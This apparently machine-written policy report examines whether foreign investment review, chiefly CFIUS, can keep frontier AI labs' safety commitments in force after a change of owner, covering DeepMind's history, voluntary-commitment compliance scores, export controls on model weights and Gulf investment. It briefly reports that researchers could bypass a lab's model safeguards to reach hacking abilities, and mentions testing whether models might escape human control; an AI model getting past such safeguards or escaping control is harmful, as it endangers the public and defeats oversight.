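# Foreign investment review and the durability of a frontier AI lab's safety commitments

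## How a change of owner can undo a lab's safety commitments

In a foreign investment review, a government examines a foreign purchase of a domestic company and decides whether it threatens national security. The government can block the purchase or allow it on conditions. These reviews can now cover frontier AI labs, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The labs have made safety commitments, which are stated policies on testing, securing, releasing, restricting or pausing their models. The law requires few of these policies, and a lab's board can usually change them. Because the owners choose the board, a new owner may be able to drop a commitment that the old owners supported.

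Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind, a London AI research company, is an early example. As part of the deal, Google promised to set up an ethics board to oversee the uses of its technology. According to The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021), it was never clear who sat on this board or how extensive its powers were. The Economist reported in 2019 that the board owned any artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks) that DeepMind might create.

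DeepMind's senior managers spent years asking Google for more independence. Singh (2021) reports in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* that their proposals included a partial spinout and a legal structure of the kind nonprofit groups use. The founders reportedly argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as what they were working towards. Google replied that the idea made no sense given how much it had invested, and DeepMind's losses had reached £477 million in 2019. Google ended the talks in April 2021. Parmy Olson broke the news in The Wall Street Journal, whose podcast *Google AI Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Gain More Autonomy* summarises it. A different body, the Advanced Technology Review Council, was to oversee DeepMind's work from then on, and senior Google executives filled most of its seats.

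Olson's account of the founders' reasoning relies on unnamed people who knew of the plans. DeepMind did not dispute that the talks took place. A spokesperson told The Verge that the company had explored different structures and still had "operational autonomy". But an owner can withdraw autonomy it has granted. In August 2026 DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chairman, and the unit's new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Hassabis described the change as a personal decision.

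After Google bought DeepMind, no regulator, court or outside foundation had the job of checking whether the promised ethics board ever met. Generally, only the parties to a contract can sue to enforce it, and Google had made its promise to the people selling DeepMind. Once the sale closed, the shareholders had been paid, the founders worked for Google, and Google owned the company. One of the sellers may still have had a right to sue, but the terms have stayed private. Google was similarly free to close a panel that had reviewed DeepMind's work with Britain's public health service since 2016. It reportedly dissolved the panel in 2019, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*, in the same month that it cancelled plans for an external advisory council on AI.

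### Shares, votes, boards and charters

A share is a unit of ownership in a company that normally carries a claim on profits and a vote, but a company can create classes of shares that separate the two. Suppose founders hold 10 shares with ten votes each and investors hold 90 shares with one vote each. The founders own a tenth of the company but have 100 of its 190 votes, a majority.

Shareholders use their votes mainly to elect the board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and approves budgets and major policies. They therefore usually influence a safety policy by choosing directors, not by voting on the policy itself. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, holders of a majority of the votes can usually remove directors without giving a reason.

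The charter, the company's founding legal document, lists the classes of shares and can give a particular class the right to elect certain directors. Amending it generally takes a board resolution and a shareholder vote, so it is harder to change than a policy on a website. A charter can also make the company a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose, though shareholders still elect those directors.

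In investment review, "control" means the power to decide important matters at a company, which even a minority shareholder can have.

### What holds a commitment in place

Most safety commitments are published policies. According to the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated documents in 2025 describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models, but most risk management initiatives remain voluntary. A company can rewrite its own policy without a sale or any outsider's agreement, as Google did in February 2025 when it removed from its AI principles a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons.

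A contract is harder for a lab to change alone, because the other party has to consent. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes Anthropic's contract with the US Department of Defense, which ruled out using its models for lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. When the department wanted those limits removed in February 2026, it had to press Anthropic to agree, and Anthropic refused. A new owner would inherit such a contract, but could agree to the change the old owner had resisted or let the contract expire. It would not need the consent of the public, whom the limits are meant to protect, because the public is not a party to the contract.

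Some labs have put protections in their charters. Anthropic's charter gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, the power to elect a majority of the board. This protects a safety policy only indirectly, by determining who elects most of the directors who can change it. A buyer with enough votes can amend a charter unless it reserves a veto for someone whose shares are not for sale.

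A lab's statutory duties survive a sale. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places legal duties on AI developers whoever owns them, and only the EU's legislators can change it. But if a lab has promised more than the law requires, the additional commitment is still a policy, a contract term or a charter provision, and a new owner can change it in the same way as any other.

### How well companies keep voluntary promises without a sale

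Published policies are weak even when ownership stays the same. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. These included adversarial testing before release ("red-teaming"), security for model weights and public reporting. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. The commitments came with no penalties or monitoring.

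Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the full team settled the rest.

The average company satisfied 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%.

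| Commitment | Average of 16 companies | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public reporting | 64% | 71% | 100% | 86% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | 75% | 50% | 100% |
| Information sharing | 53% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 35% | 67% | 0% | 67% |
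| Third-party reporting of flaws | 34% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Model weight security | 23% | 67% | 67% | 33% |

The average score for weight security is uncertain. Wang and colleagues give 17% in their summary and 23% in their detailed results. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which scores 100% in their table but is listed in their text among 11 companies that scored zero. Weight security is the lowest-scoring commitment under either figure.

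These scores measure disclosure, which is only a rough guide to conduct. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security in detail. Other scores are generous. Several companies got full marks for watermarking because they make no audio or images to watermark. The researchers also gave credit for steps that met a minimum standard even where a company's other behavior conflicted with them. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

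The wording also made the commitments easier to evade. The July 2023 version applied only to models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, so a signatory slightly behind the leaders could have read it as requiring nothing yet. The September version set the threshold at each company's own best model. Only two companies, Google and Inflection, showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams, which in this study meant naming such a team and giving it adequate resources or authority.

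When a lab changes owners, the lack of monitoring matters more than any single score. A new owner could cut the funding for a commitment without changing its text, and so avoid having to defend a repeal in public. Outsiders would have little record to help them notice the cut.

### How ownership reaches policy

A buyer with a majority of the votes can undo the commitments most directly by removing the directors who disagree and electing others. The new board then amends the safety policy or appoints a chief executive who will. Shareholders of a private Delaware company can often replace directors by written consent, without a meeting, so the whole sequence can take a day. A charter that lets someone else elect part of the board would slow or stop this.

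A parent company that owns all of a lab seldom needs drastic measures to undo its safety commitments, because it can give the lab instructions. Turner, a research scientist who left DeepMind in 2026, tried to stop Google from selling its AI to the Pentagon without limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. About 250 employees signed a petition. Turner also sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms, which Hassabis passed to senior policy staff. Employees had no vote, and Google signed anyway, on terms that Turner considers weaker than OpenAI's. This is one participant's account, and Turner warns that readers cannot verify its descriptions of private conversations. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reported that Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, resigned that October over the company's military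 contracts.

Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind explains only part of this. Money and government pressure also affect independent labs. OpenAI, which has no parent company of that kind, signed its own Pentagon deal two months before Google did. But after the sale, DeepMind's leaders could no longer refuse such a deal on their own authority.

A minority investor can influence a lab's safety policy through veto rights, even if those rights don't cover safety. An investor that puts in a large sum can commonly veto decisions such as issuing new shares, borrowing, approving the annual budget or selling the company. Suppose a lab wants to hold back a model for six months of further testing and has to raise money to cover the lost revenue. An investor that can block the new shares can make the delay unaffordable without the board ever voting on the safety question.

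An investor can influence a lab without any formal right to do so. Investors often pay in instalments, and a lab that needs the next one has reason to avoid displeasing the investor. The lab is more dependent still if the investor also supplies its computing power. Axios reported that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist until 2026, left to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation, with Google as both investor and cloud provider. Dean said that the new company might make decisions that were not in its purest financial interests. Its freedom to do so will depend partly on the terms Google set for its money and servers, which a charter does not control.

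An investor can also weaken a commitment by gaining access to confidential information. A board seat, a board observer seat or a contractual right to information may give the investor access to unreleased test results, security designs or even the model weights. If the investor passes this information on or protects it poorly, the lab has failed to keep its promise to secure its models, even though its policy hasn't changed. This is why investment reviewers look at access to technical information as well as voting rights.

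A buyer can acquire a lab's staff and technology without acquiring the company. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders and most of its staff, and paid for a license to its models. Inflection remained a separate company and a signatory to the White House commitments, but most of the people who had been carrying them out now worked for Microsoft. Microsoft had signed the same commitments, so the move made little difference in that case. A buyer that had signed nothing could hire a lab's researchers or buy a copy of its weights in the same way, without taking on the lab's published policies.

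### The legal tools and their two jobs

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), an interagency body led by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments for national security risk. It can negotiate conditions on a deal or refer it to the president, who can block it. It has no authority over a purchase by a purely American buyer.

The conditions usually take the form of a national security agreement, a binding contract between the government and the parties to the deal. It may, for example, restrict who can see certain data or require the company to appoint a security officer approved by the government.

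Under a voting trust, the owners give trustees legal title to their shares and the right to vote them, but keep the financial benefit. The US government uses such trusts for some foreign-owned companies that do classified work.

A golden share is a special share that lets its holder, usually a government, veto specified decisions, such as selling the company, moving its headquarters or changing its charter. The holder has this veto however small its economic stake.

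Each of these tools can be used to keep an unwanted owner out or to keep a policy in force under an owner who is let in, but success at one is little evidence of success at the other. A lab's existing board is still free to drop its testing policy after CFIUS blocks a takeover. If CFIUS instead approves the takeover with conditions, the testing policy is protected only if those conditions include it, and officials who are mainly worried about espionage may have no reason to include it.

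DeepMind's sellers tried to hold Google to safety commitments through a private agreement that called for an ethics board. The board could have bound Google only if someone outside the company had the right to find out whether the board was meeting and the standing to sue if it was not.

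## Which investments in an AI lab can be reviewed

If CFIUS has authority over a foreign takeover of an American lab, it can provide the outside check that Google's promise to DeepMind lacked, because it can monitor the conditions it attaches to the deal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026), CFIUS can review deals that could give a foreigner control of a U.S. business, some purchases of real estate, and certain noncontrolling investments in TID (technology, infrastructure and data) U.S. businesses. These businesses deal in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data.

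### Foreign persons and control

The investor has to be a foreign person, which means a foreign national, government or company, or any entity that one of these controls. A Delaware fund that a foreign government controls therefore counts as foreign. A company set up abroad generally doesn't count if US nationals ultimately own most of its equity.

*§ 800.208 Control*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), defines control as the power "to determine, direct, or decide important matters affecting an entity", whether or not the holder uses it. This power can come from a majority of the votes, board seats, a contract, a special share or an informal agreement to act together. The definition lists ten important matters, including selling major assets, approving the budget, choosing new lines of business, ending significant contracts and appointing senior managers.

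Several entries on the list affect safety policies, though the list doesn't include them by name. An investor that can set a lab's rules for handling non-public technical information has a say in how the lab protects its model weights. An investor that can dismiss the chief executive or veto the budget can influence how long the lab tests a model before release. The list also covers "similarly important matters", and CFIUS could reasonably treat the release of a new frontier model as one of them.

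The size of a stake matters less than the rights that come with it, as the regulation's own examples show:

| Foreign investor's stake | Rights | Control? |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | Can terminate the company's significant contracts | Yes |
| 9% | Can veto important matters, including the dismissal of senior executives | Yes |
| 13% | One of seven board seats, plus standard minority protections | No |
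| 20% | Has irrevocably agreed to stay passive, but keeps two standard protections | No |

The standard protections let a minority investor guard the value of its own shares, for example by blocking a sale of all the company's assets or buying enough new shares to keep its percentage from shrinking. The power to stop a lab from issuing any new shares goes beyond these protections and may give an investor control, because issuing equity is one of the ten important matters.

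Several small foreign investors can together control a company. In one example, five foreign investors who own half of a company between them have control only because they have informally agreed to vote as a block. CFIUS also considers whether the investors belong to the same foreign government.

### Minority stakes and passive holdings

In a TID U.S. business, CFIUS can also review a "covered investment", which falls short of control. According to the definition on FindLaw, the investor must get at least one of the following:

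- access to material non-public technical information
- a seat on the board, an observer's seat, or the right to nominate a director
- any involvement in substantive decisions, other than by voting shares

For critical technology, the relevant decisions are those about its use, development, acquisition or release. A contractual right to be consulted before a lab releases a model could therefore make even a tiny stake reviewable, if the model counts as critical technology. Technical information means what someone would need to design, develop, test or produce the technology, which might include training methods or security designs but doesn't include quarterly accounts.

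A covered investment has no minimum size. In an example from the eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations*, a foreign company makes a covered investment when it buys 4% of a business that produces a critical technology and gets the right to observe its board meetings.

CFIUS regulations exempt a foreign holding of 10% or less from control review if the investor holds it "solely for the purpose of passive investment". The investor must not plan to exercise control, have any purpose other than passive investment, or do anything inconsistent with that purpose. A 9% investor with a veto over firing executives doesn't qualify. The exemption also doesn't apply to covered investments, so a 2% stake that comes with an observer's seat at a TID U.S. business can still be reviewed. But a stake above 10% may fall outside review if it gives the investor neither control nor any of the three covered rights.

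A lab can be a TID U.S. business because of its data, even if its models aren't critical technology. Sensitive personal data includes identifiable health information if the company collects it from more than a million people. Many people tell chatbots about their illnesses, so the largest labs plausibly qualify. A foreign investment that came with a board or observer seat would then be reviewable. But a right to be consulted about model releases would not be enough by itself, because those decisions concern the lab's technology, not its users' data.

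### Filing and review

Filing with CFIUS is usually voluntary, but CFIUS can review an unfiled deal at any time, even years after it closed, and can seek to undo it. Many parties choose to file because clearance limits CFIUS's power to reopen the deal later.

The parties must file in two situations. The first is when a foreign investor buys at least 25% of the votes in a TID U.S. business and a foreign government holds at least 49% of the votes in that investor. The second is when the business produces or develops a critical technology that it would need a US license to export to the investor. The second rule has no minimum stake, so a covered investment of 1% could require a filing. It can also apply because of a foreign shareholder with a large stake in the investor. In one of the regulation's examples, the parties must file because a national of another country owns 25% of the investor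 and exports to that country need a license, even though exports to the investor's own country do not.

Some investors are exempt, including many from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom when they take noncontrolling stakes. An investment fund can also avoid mandatory filing if an American general partner runs it and its foreign backers stay within certain limits. But if a foreign backer gets access to a lab's non-public technical information, its own indirect investment can require a filing.

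When filing is mandatory, the parties must file at least 30 days before closing. They can submit a short declaration, which CFIUS assesses in 30 days, or a full notice, which starts a 45-day review. CFIUS can follow the review with a 45-day investigation, which it can extend by 15 days in extraordinary circumstances. If CFIUS refers the deal to the president, the president has 15 days to decide.

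CFIUS rarely stops deals. According to the Congressional Research Service, it received 140 declarations and 207 notices in 2025. It adopted mitigation, meaning conditions that reduce a deal's national security risk, for 25 of the notices. Parties abandoned seven deals because CFIUS could not resolve its concerns or because they refused its conditions. Presidents have prohibited 11 transactions since 1990, and none of the target companies was a frontier lab. The Treasury has proposed a Known Investor Program to simplify reviews for frequent filers, in keeping with the America First Investment Policy, a 2025 presidential memorandum.

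### Why export controls matter

Whether a model counts as critical technology depends mainly on export control law. The eCFR's *§ 800.215 Critical technologies* includes weapons, nuclear equipment, dangerous pathogens, and many items on the Commerce Control List, which covers products and technologies that may require an export license. It also includes "emerging and foundational technologies" that the Commerce Department controls under section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. By adding a technology to its controls, Commerce can give CFIUS authority over more minority investments without changing the investment rules.

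In January 2025, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which added the weights of certain advanced models to Commerce's export control list as entry 4E091. The entry covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations whose developers keep the weights private, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). The rule required a license to export such weights anywhere in the world, with a presumption that Commerce would refuse. If Commerce had enforced the rule, most foreign investors wanting a board or observer seat at a lab with such a model would have had to file with CFIUS.

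The Trump administration abandoned the rule before companies had to comply. In May 2025 Commerce told its staff not to enforce the rule and announced that it was rescinding it. But the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that Commerce never completed the rescission. The rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations and remained legally in effect. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes the same situation.

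This leaves unsettled whether CFIUS should treat weights above the threshold as critical technology. On a literal reading, they are still on the Commerce Control List and may still qualify, even though Commerce doesn't require anyone to get a license. GAO considered only whether Commerce should have reported its non-enforcement policy to Congress, not investment review. Given the uncertainty, a cautious investor might file with CFIUS.

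The Commerce Department returned to controlling AI models in summer 2026, this time at a single company. On June 12 it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could access its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Another US company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards and use the models' full hacking abilities.

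Commerce had used "is informed" letters like this one before, including for Nvidia's exports to China (HSF Kramer, *License to Model*, 2026). Anthropic had no quick way to exclude only foreigners, so it disabled both models for everyone. It told reporters that the letter had not specified the security concern and called the matter a misunderstanding (AP, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). On June 26 Commerce let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5. It lifted the restrictions on both models on June 30 (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

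The letter cited 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of section 1758, which the CFIUS definition of critical technology also cites. Commerce has said that any technology it identifies under that section is critical technology for CFIUS, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Ease Path to Export Controls on Critical Technologies*. If the letter was valid, the two models were arguably critical technology for the 18 days the controls lasted. Because the license requirement applied to every foreign person, nearly any foreign investor that agreed to a covered investment in Anthropic during those days would then have had to file with CFIUS.

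One weakness in the argument is that Commerce may not have followed the process Section 1758 sets out for identifying emerging technologies. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asked whether the department had completed the interagency and public notice steps that the law requires. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary.

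Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises the separate objection that a person who sends a prompt to Fable never sees its weights or source code, so answering the prompt may not "release" any technology. Commerce could reply that users can train a rival model on the answers (distillation), but under its own rules, potential access alone has not counted as a release. A customer sued over the letter in June on related grounds. The objection matters less for CFIUS, because a lab's weights can be controlled technology even if its chat service isn't an export.

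The timing of an investment also matters, because parties generally judge whether a technology is critical on the date they sign a binding agreement or settle the main terms. The letter that arrived in June 2026 would have created no new duty to file for an investor that signed in May or July. Investors also could not easily predict when Commerce might impose the controls again. The letter lifting the controls set no criteria for reimposing them and provided for no hearing or appeal, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*.

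### Whether a weaker safety policy is a national security risk

Even when CFIUS can review a deal, it can act only on national security risks. Its regulations divide such a risk into three parts. The threat is the foreign investor's intent and capability to harm national security. The vulnerability is how susceptible the US business is to that harm. The consequence is what could happen if the investor exploited the vulnerability.

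Suppose a foreign company wants to buy a lab whose next model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, and the company plans to halve the time spent testing the model. The vulnerability and the consequence are fairly easy to show. The lab has a dangerous model, and criminals could use it to attack hospitals or power stations if it were released with poor safeguards. The threat is harder to show, because the buyer may only want to make money sooner.

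The argument that the plan is a national security risk depends on what the buyer might do, whatever its motives. To block a deal, the president needs credible evidence that the foreign person "might take action that threatens to impair" national security. A careless owner could do that without meaning the United States any harm. CFIUS can consider factors beyond those listed in the law, which include critical technologies and critical infrastructure. A 2022 executive order added cybersecurity. In June 2026 the government restricted two of Anthropic's models because of a way around their safeguards. This suggests that an owner's plan to remove safeguards can also be a national security problem.

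The first argument against it is that an American owner could lawfully do the same thing. Congress has not made the lab's testing policy mandatory, so if CFIUS enforced the policy, it would in effect be writing a safety law that applied only to labs with foreign investors. The president must also find that no other law gives adequate authority to deal with the risk. Commerce's letter to Anthropic makes that finding harder, since the government used export controls for this purpose. Finally, an investor's commercial impatience is weak evidence that the investor intends to harm national security.

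Some safety commitments probably fit CFIUS's national security test better than others. A promise to protect model weights fits well, because a foreign owner could copy the weights or let its government have them. A promise to test whether models can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons also has an obvious link to national security. CFIUS is less familiar with promises to test whether a model might escape human control, though officials could plausibly describe that as a security risk. A promise to study a model's effects on employment would be very hard to fit under the test. If a lab has promised to limit military uses of its models, defense officials on the committee may prefer an owner that would drop the promise.

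### Gulf money in the labs

The Gulf states have become major investors in frontier labs. The sovereign fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 founded MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor, in 2024. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the United Arab Emirates' national security adviser. MGX joined OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round in October 2024 and xAI's $6 billion round that December. It then co-led Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026. The Qatar Investment Authority, a sovereign wealth fund, invested in the same xAI round and in Anthropic's rounds of September 2025 and February 2026. SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026, and the xAI stakes became stakes in a larger company.

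Both funds are foreign persons, and neither comes from a country whose investors get exemptions. But their purchases were far below the 25% stake at which a government-owned investor must file. Anthropic's February round valued it at $380 billion, so a 10% stake would have cost $38 billion, more than the entire round raised. In OpenAI's 2024 round, at a valuation of $157 billion, all the investors together bought about 4% of the company.

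CFIUS's authority to review the stakes depends on the rights that came with them, and the contracts that set out those rights are private. If MGX got only shares and ordinary financial reports, its investment was probably outside CFIUS's authority. A board observer seat would probably have brought the investment within that authority, because the labs hold so much sensitive personal data. If MGX and Mubadala both hold stakes in the same lab, CFIUS could consider the two holdings together, since both funds have ties to the same government.

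The labs announced these funding rounds without mentioning CFIUS. The law requires the committee to keep filings confidential, and its annual reports give mostly totals. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the Gulf investors filed and got clearance, accepted conditions, or had no need to file.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed the risks of Gulf money in a memo to staff that WIRED published in July 2025. He wanted purely financial investments that gave the investors no control, but he acknowledged that the hope of more money in later rounds could give them some soft power over the company. The CFIUS rules on minority stakes don't deal well with this kind of influence, because they depend on an investor's formal rights.

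Anthropic had earlier turned away some Gulf money on its own. The bankrupt crypto exchange FTX owned nearly 8% of the company and sold most of that stake in March 2024. CNBC reported that Anthropic, citing national security, told the bankers running the sale it would not accept Saudi investors. The largest buyer was a Mubadala company from Abu Dhabi. The shares reportedly carried no voting rights, so a Saudi investor might well have been able to buy them without a CFIUS review. Anthropic's refusal was stricter than the law, but its later managers or owners could drop that policy.

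In 2022, Prosperity7, the venture capital arm of the Saudi state oil company Aramco, led a $25 million funding round for Rain AI, a California startup that designed AI chips and had Sam Altman of OpenAI as an early investor. Bloomberg reported in November 2023 that CFIUS had made Prosperity7 sell its shares, which Grep VC, a Silicon Valley investor, bought. The government did not publish its reasons. The case suggests that CFIUS can force the sale of a minority stake in a small AI company after the investment is made. It is weaker evidence about frontier labs, because export control law covers advanced chips much more clearly than AI models. It also has no bearing on safety commitments, because the remedy was to remove the investor.

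### What CFIUS cannot review

The largest gap in CFIUS's authority is that it cannot review purchases by American buyers. If a US technology company bought a frontier lab and closed its safety team, the committee could not intervene. Competition authorities could review the purchase, but only for harm to competition.

This gap matters because the labs' biggest corporate backers are American. After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of the company, far more than any Gulf fund. Amazon and Google are major investors in Anthropic and also supply much of its computing power. A complete takeover by one of these American companies would not lead to foreign investment review, though an observer's seat for a Qatari fund could lead to months of it.

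Some foreign influence is also not subject to review, because CFIUS reviews investments and acquisitions, not every commercial relationship. A lab may depend on a foreign customer or data center without selling any shares. CFIUS can, however, review a foreign company's purchase of part of a lab's business. In one example from the CFIUS regulations, on the website CustomsMobile, the purchase is reviewable when a foreign company buys assets that an American company operates as a business, planning to use them abroad. But a foreign company that only licensed a copy of a lab's weights, without taking over any staff or operations, would probably not be acquiring a business, so the government would have to rely on export controls.

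### Reviews in Britain, the EU and China

Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers review purchases by investors of any nationality, including British ones. An investor must notify the government before its shares or votes pass 25%, 50% or 75% in a company working in one of 17 sensitive areas, which include AI. Such a purchase is legally void if completed without approval. Ministers can also review smaller investments that give the buyer material influence over a company's policy, and some purchases of assets, including intellectual property. They could therefore review a new purchase like Google's acquisition of DeepMind.

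Britain's 2021 regulations require notification for AI only where a company develops it for identifying people, objects or events, for advanced robotics, or for cybersecurity. A general-purpose lab might have to work out whether its models fit one of these purposes. Ministers can act only on a risk to national security, so Britain also faces the question of whether a weaker safety policy counts as one.

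In the European Union, each member state decides whether to block or allow an investment on its territory. The European Commission can give an opinion but can't veto a deal. Under revised rules that EU negotiators agreed in December 2025, every member state must have a screening system and must screen foreign investments in certain sensitive fields, including AI and semiconductors. The rules also cover investments that foreigners make through companies they control inside the EU, but not purchases by entirely European buyers. The rules will apply after an 18-month transition period.

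China has claimed authority over the sale of an AI company that had moved its headquarters abroad. Manus, which makes AI agents, began as a Chinese startup and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Meta announced in December 2025 that it was buying the company, reportedly for more than $2 billion. The following month, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and overseas investment. In April 2026 China's main economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, reportedly prohibited the purchase and told the companies to unwind it. Meta had by then begun to bring Manus's staff and technology into its own business, and an order that reverses a change of ownership can't remove the knowledge engineers have already gained.

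## What a national security agreement can require, and who enforces it

When CFIUS finds that a foreign investment poses a national security risk, it can still clear the deal if the parties sign a national security agreement. Such an agreement differs from Google's promise to DeepMind's sellers because the US government is a party to it and can inspect the company, fine it and sometimes force the investor to sell. CFIUS sometimes accepts a letter of assurance instead, and it can impose conditions by order if the parties won't agree to them.

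### How an agreement comes about

Under the U.S. Code, CFIUS can use an agreement to mitigate only a risk that "arises as a result of the covered transaction". If a foreign company wants to buy a third of a frontier lab that already has weak security, CFIUS can require the lab to keep its model weights away from the new investor. It would have more trouble justifying a clause requiring protection against ordinary criminals, who threatened the lab before the investor arrived. A clause on safety testing would need a similar link to the deal, such as evidence that the investor planned to cut the tests.

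CFIUS must also conclude that no other law gives the government adequate authority over the risk. It then proposes terms, often by sending the parties a first draft. Treasury negotiates alongside at least one other agency with an interest in the deal, such as the Defense Department.

The negotiation can be quick. Treasury proposed in 2024 that parties should normally have three business days to answer each proposal. Commenters objected that CFIUS sometimes drafted terms with a poor understanding of the company, and that managers needed time to work out how the terms would affect its operations. The final rule, in the Federal Register's *Penalty Provisions, Provision of Information, Negotiation of Mitigation Agreements, and Other Procedures* (2024), lets CFIUS choose whether to set a deadline, which can be as short as three business days. CFIUS can reject the filing of a party that doesn't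 give a substantive answer in time.

Parties that need more time can ask to withdraw their notice and refile it, which restarts the review period. In 2025, parties withdrew 61 notices and refiled 51 of them, mostly after CFIUS had told them the deal posed a risk and they wanted more time to consider CFIUS's terms. They abandoned the other ten deals, seven because of CFIUS's concerns or terms and three for commercial reasons.

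Before CFIUS signs, it must determine that the agreement resolves the national security concerns. It has to consider whether the terms are reasonably calculated to be effective, to allow compliance "in an appropriately verifiable way", and to enable effective monitoring and enforcement. A promise to "test every model thoroughly" would do badly on verifiability because an inspector couldn't tell whether the lab had kept it, but an inspector could check a promise to give a named outside evaluator 30 days with each model before release.

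Treasury then designates the agencies that will monitor the agreement. Since 2019 it has always chosen itself and at least one other agency. These agencies must write a compliance plan that covers how they will monitor the company, how often they will review it, whether they will use an outside monitor, and what they will do if the parties don't cooperate.

### The usual clauses

CFIUS doesn't publish the terms of individual agreements, but its annual report lists the kinds of clause it used that year. The main ones in CFIUS's report for 2025 were these:

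| Clause | What the company has to do |
|---|---|
| Security officer | Appoint a government-approved person to oversee compliance |
| Security director | Give a government-approved person a seat on the board |
| Limits on access | Let only authorized people use certain technology, systems or facilities |
| Location | Keep certain operations in the United States, and notify the government before moving stored data so that it can object |
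| Vendor approval | Buy certain products or services only from authorized suppliers |
| Contact with the investor | Restrict communications, and get approval before foreign nationals visit |
| Audits and monitors | Let an independent firm check compliance |
| Incident reports | Tell the monitoring agencies about actual or suspected violations |
| Later changes | Get approval before the investor gains more shares or rights |
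| Continued supply | Keep supplying the government for a set period, and consult it before some business decisions |

Other directors' main duty is to the company and its shareholders, but CFIUS expects a security director to act in what they reasonably believe is the national security interest of the United States. The director must be willing to meet the monitoring agencies without anyone else from the company present, and must report any conflict with another role at the company. A single security director on a lab's board could be outvoted, but could still warn the government if the board was about to give the investor access to an unreleased model.

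Access limits are easier to check than most promises. If a lab must keep its weights on a separate network, inspectors can examine the network's controls and access records. Vendor approval closes another route to the weights, since an investor barred from the lab's own computers might otherwise reach them through a cloud supplier or a contractor.

Companies often hire outside monitors to check their compliance, which creates a conflict of interest. The law requires CFIUS to ensure that such a monitor owes the parties no fiduciary duty, meaning no legal duty to put their interests first. The company's chief executive, or a designee, must also certify that the compliance information the company sends the government is accurate and complete.

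The clause on later changes matters to a lab that raises money often. A foreign fund might buy 3% of the lab with no special rights, then ask for a board observer seat in the next round. Without the clause, the government might learn about the seat only after the fund had started attending meetings.

In July 2026 CFIUS published a risk matrix, a table of eight common kinds of risk with sample conditions for each. The eight are critical infrastructure, cybersecurity, information security, personal data security, product integrity, proximity to sensitive sites, supply assurance and technology transfer. The sample conditions include periodic reviews and testing of source code, and a duty to maintain existing design, development and production processes. That duty is probably the closest existing model for a clause that would make a lab keep its testing program. But the product integrity category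 covers companies that supply critical national security missions, and none of the eight covers potential harm to the public from ordinary use of a company's products. The list isn't exhaustive, so CFIUS could go beyond it.

### How closely the government watches

CFIUS adopted mitigation measures for 12% of the notices filed in 2025, but cleared only 7% with a signed agreement. In most of the other mitigation cases, the parties had abandoned the deal, and CFIUS set terms to control the risk until the investor had exited.

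| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Notices | 209 | 207 |
| Notices with any mitigation | 25 | 25 |
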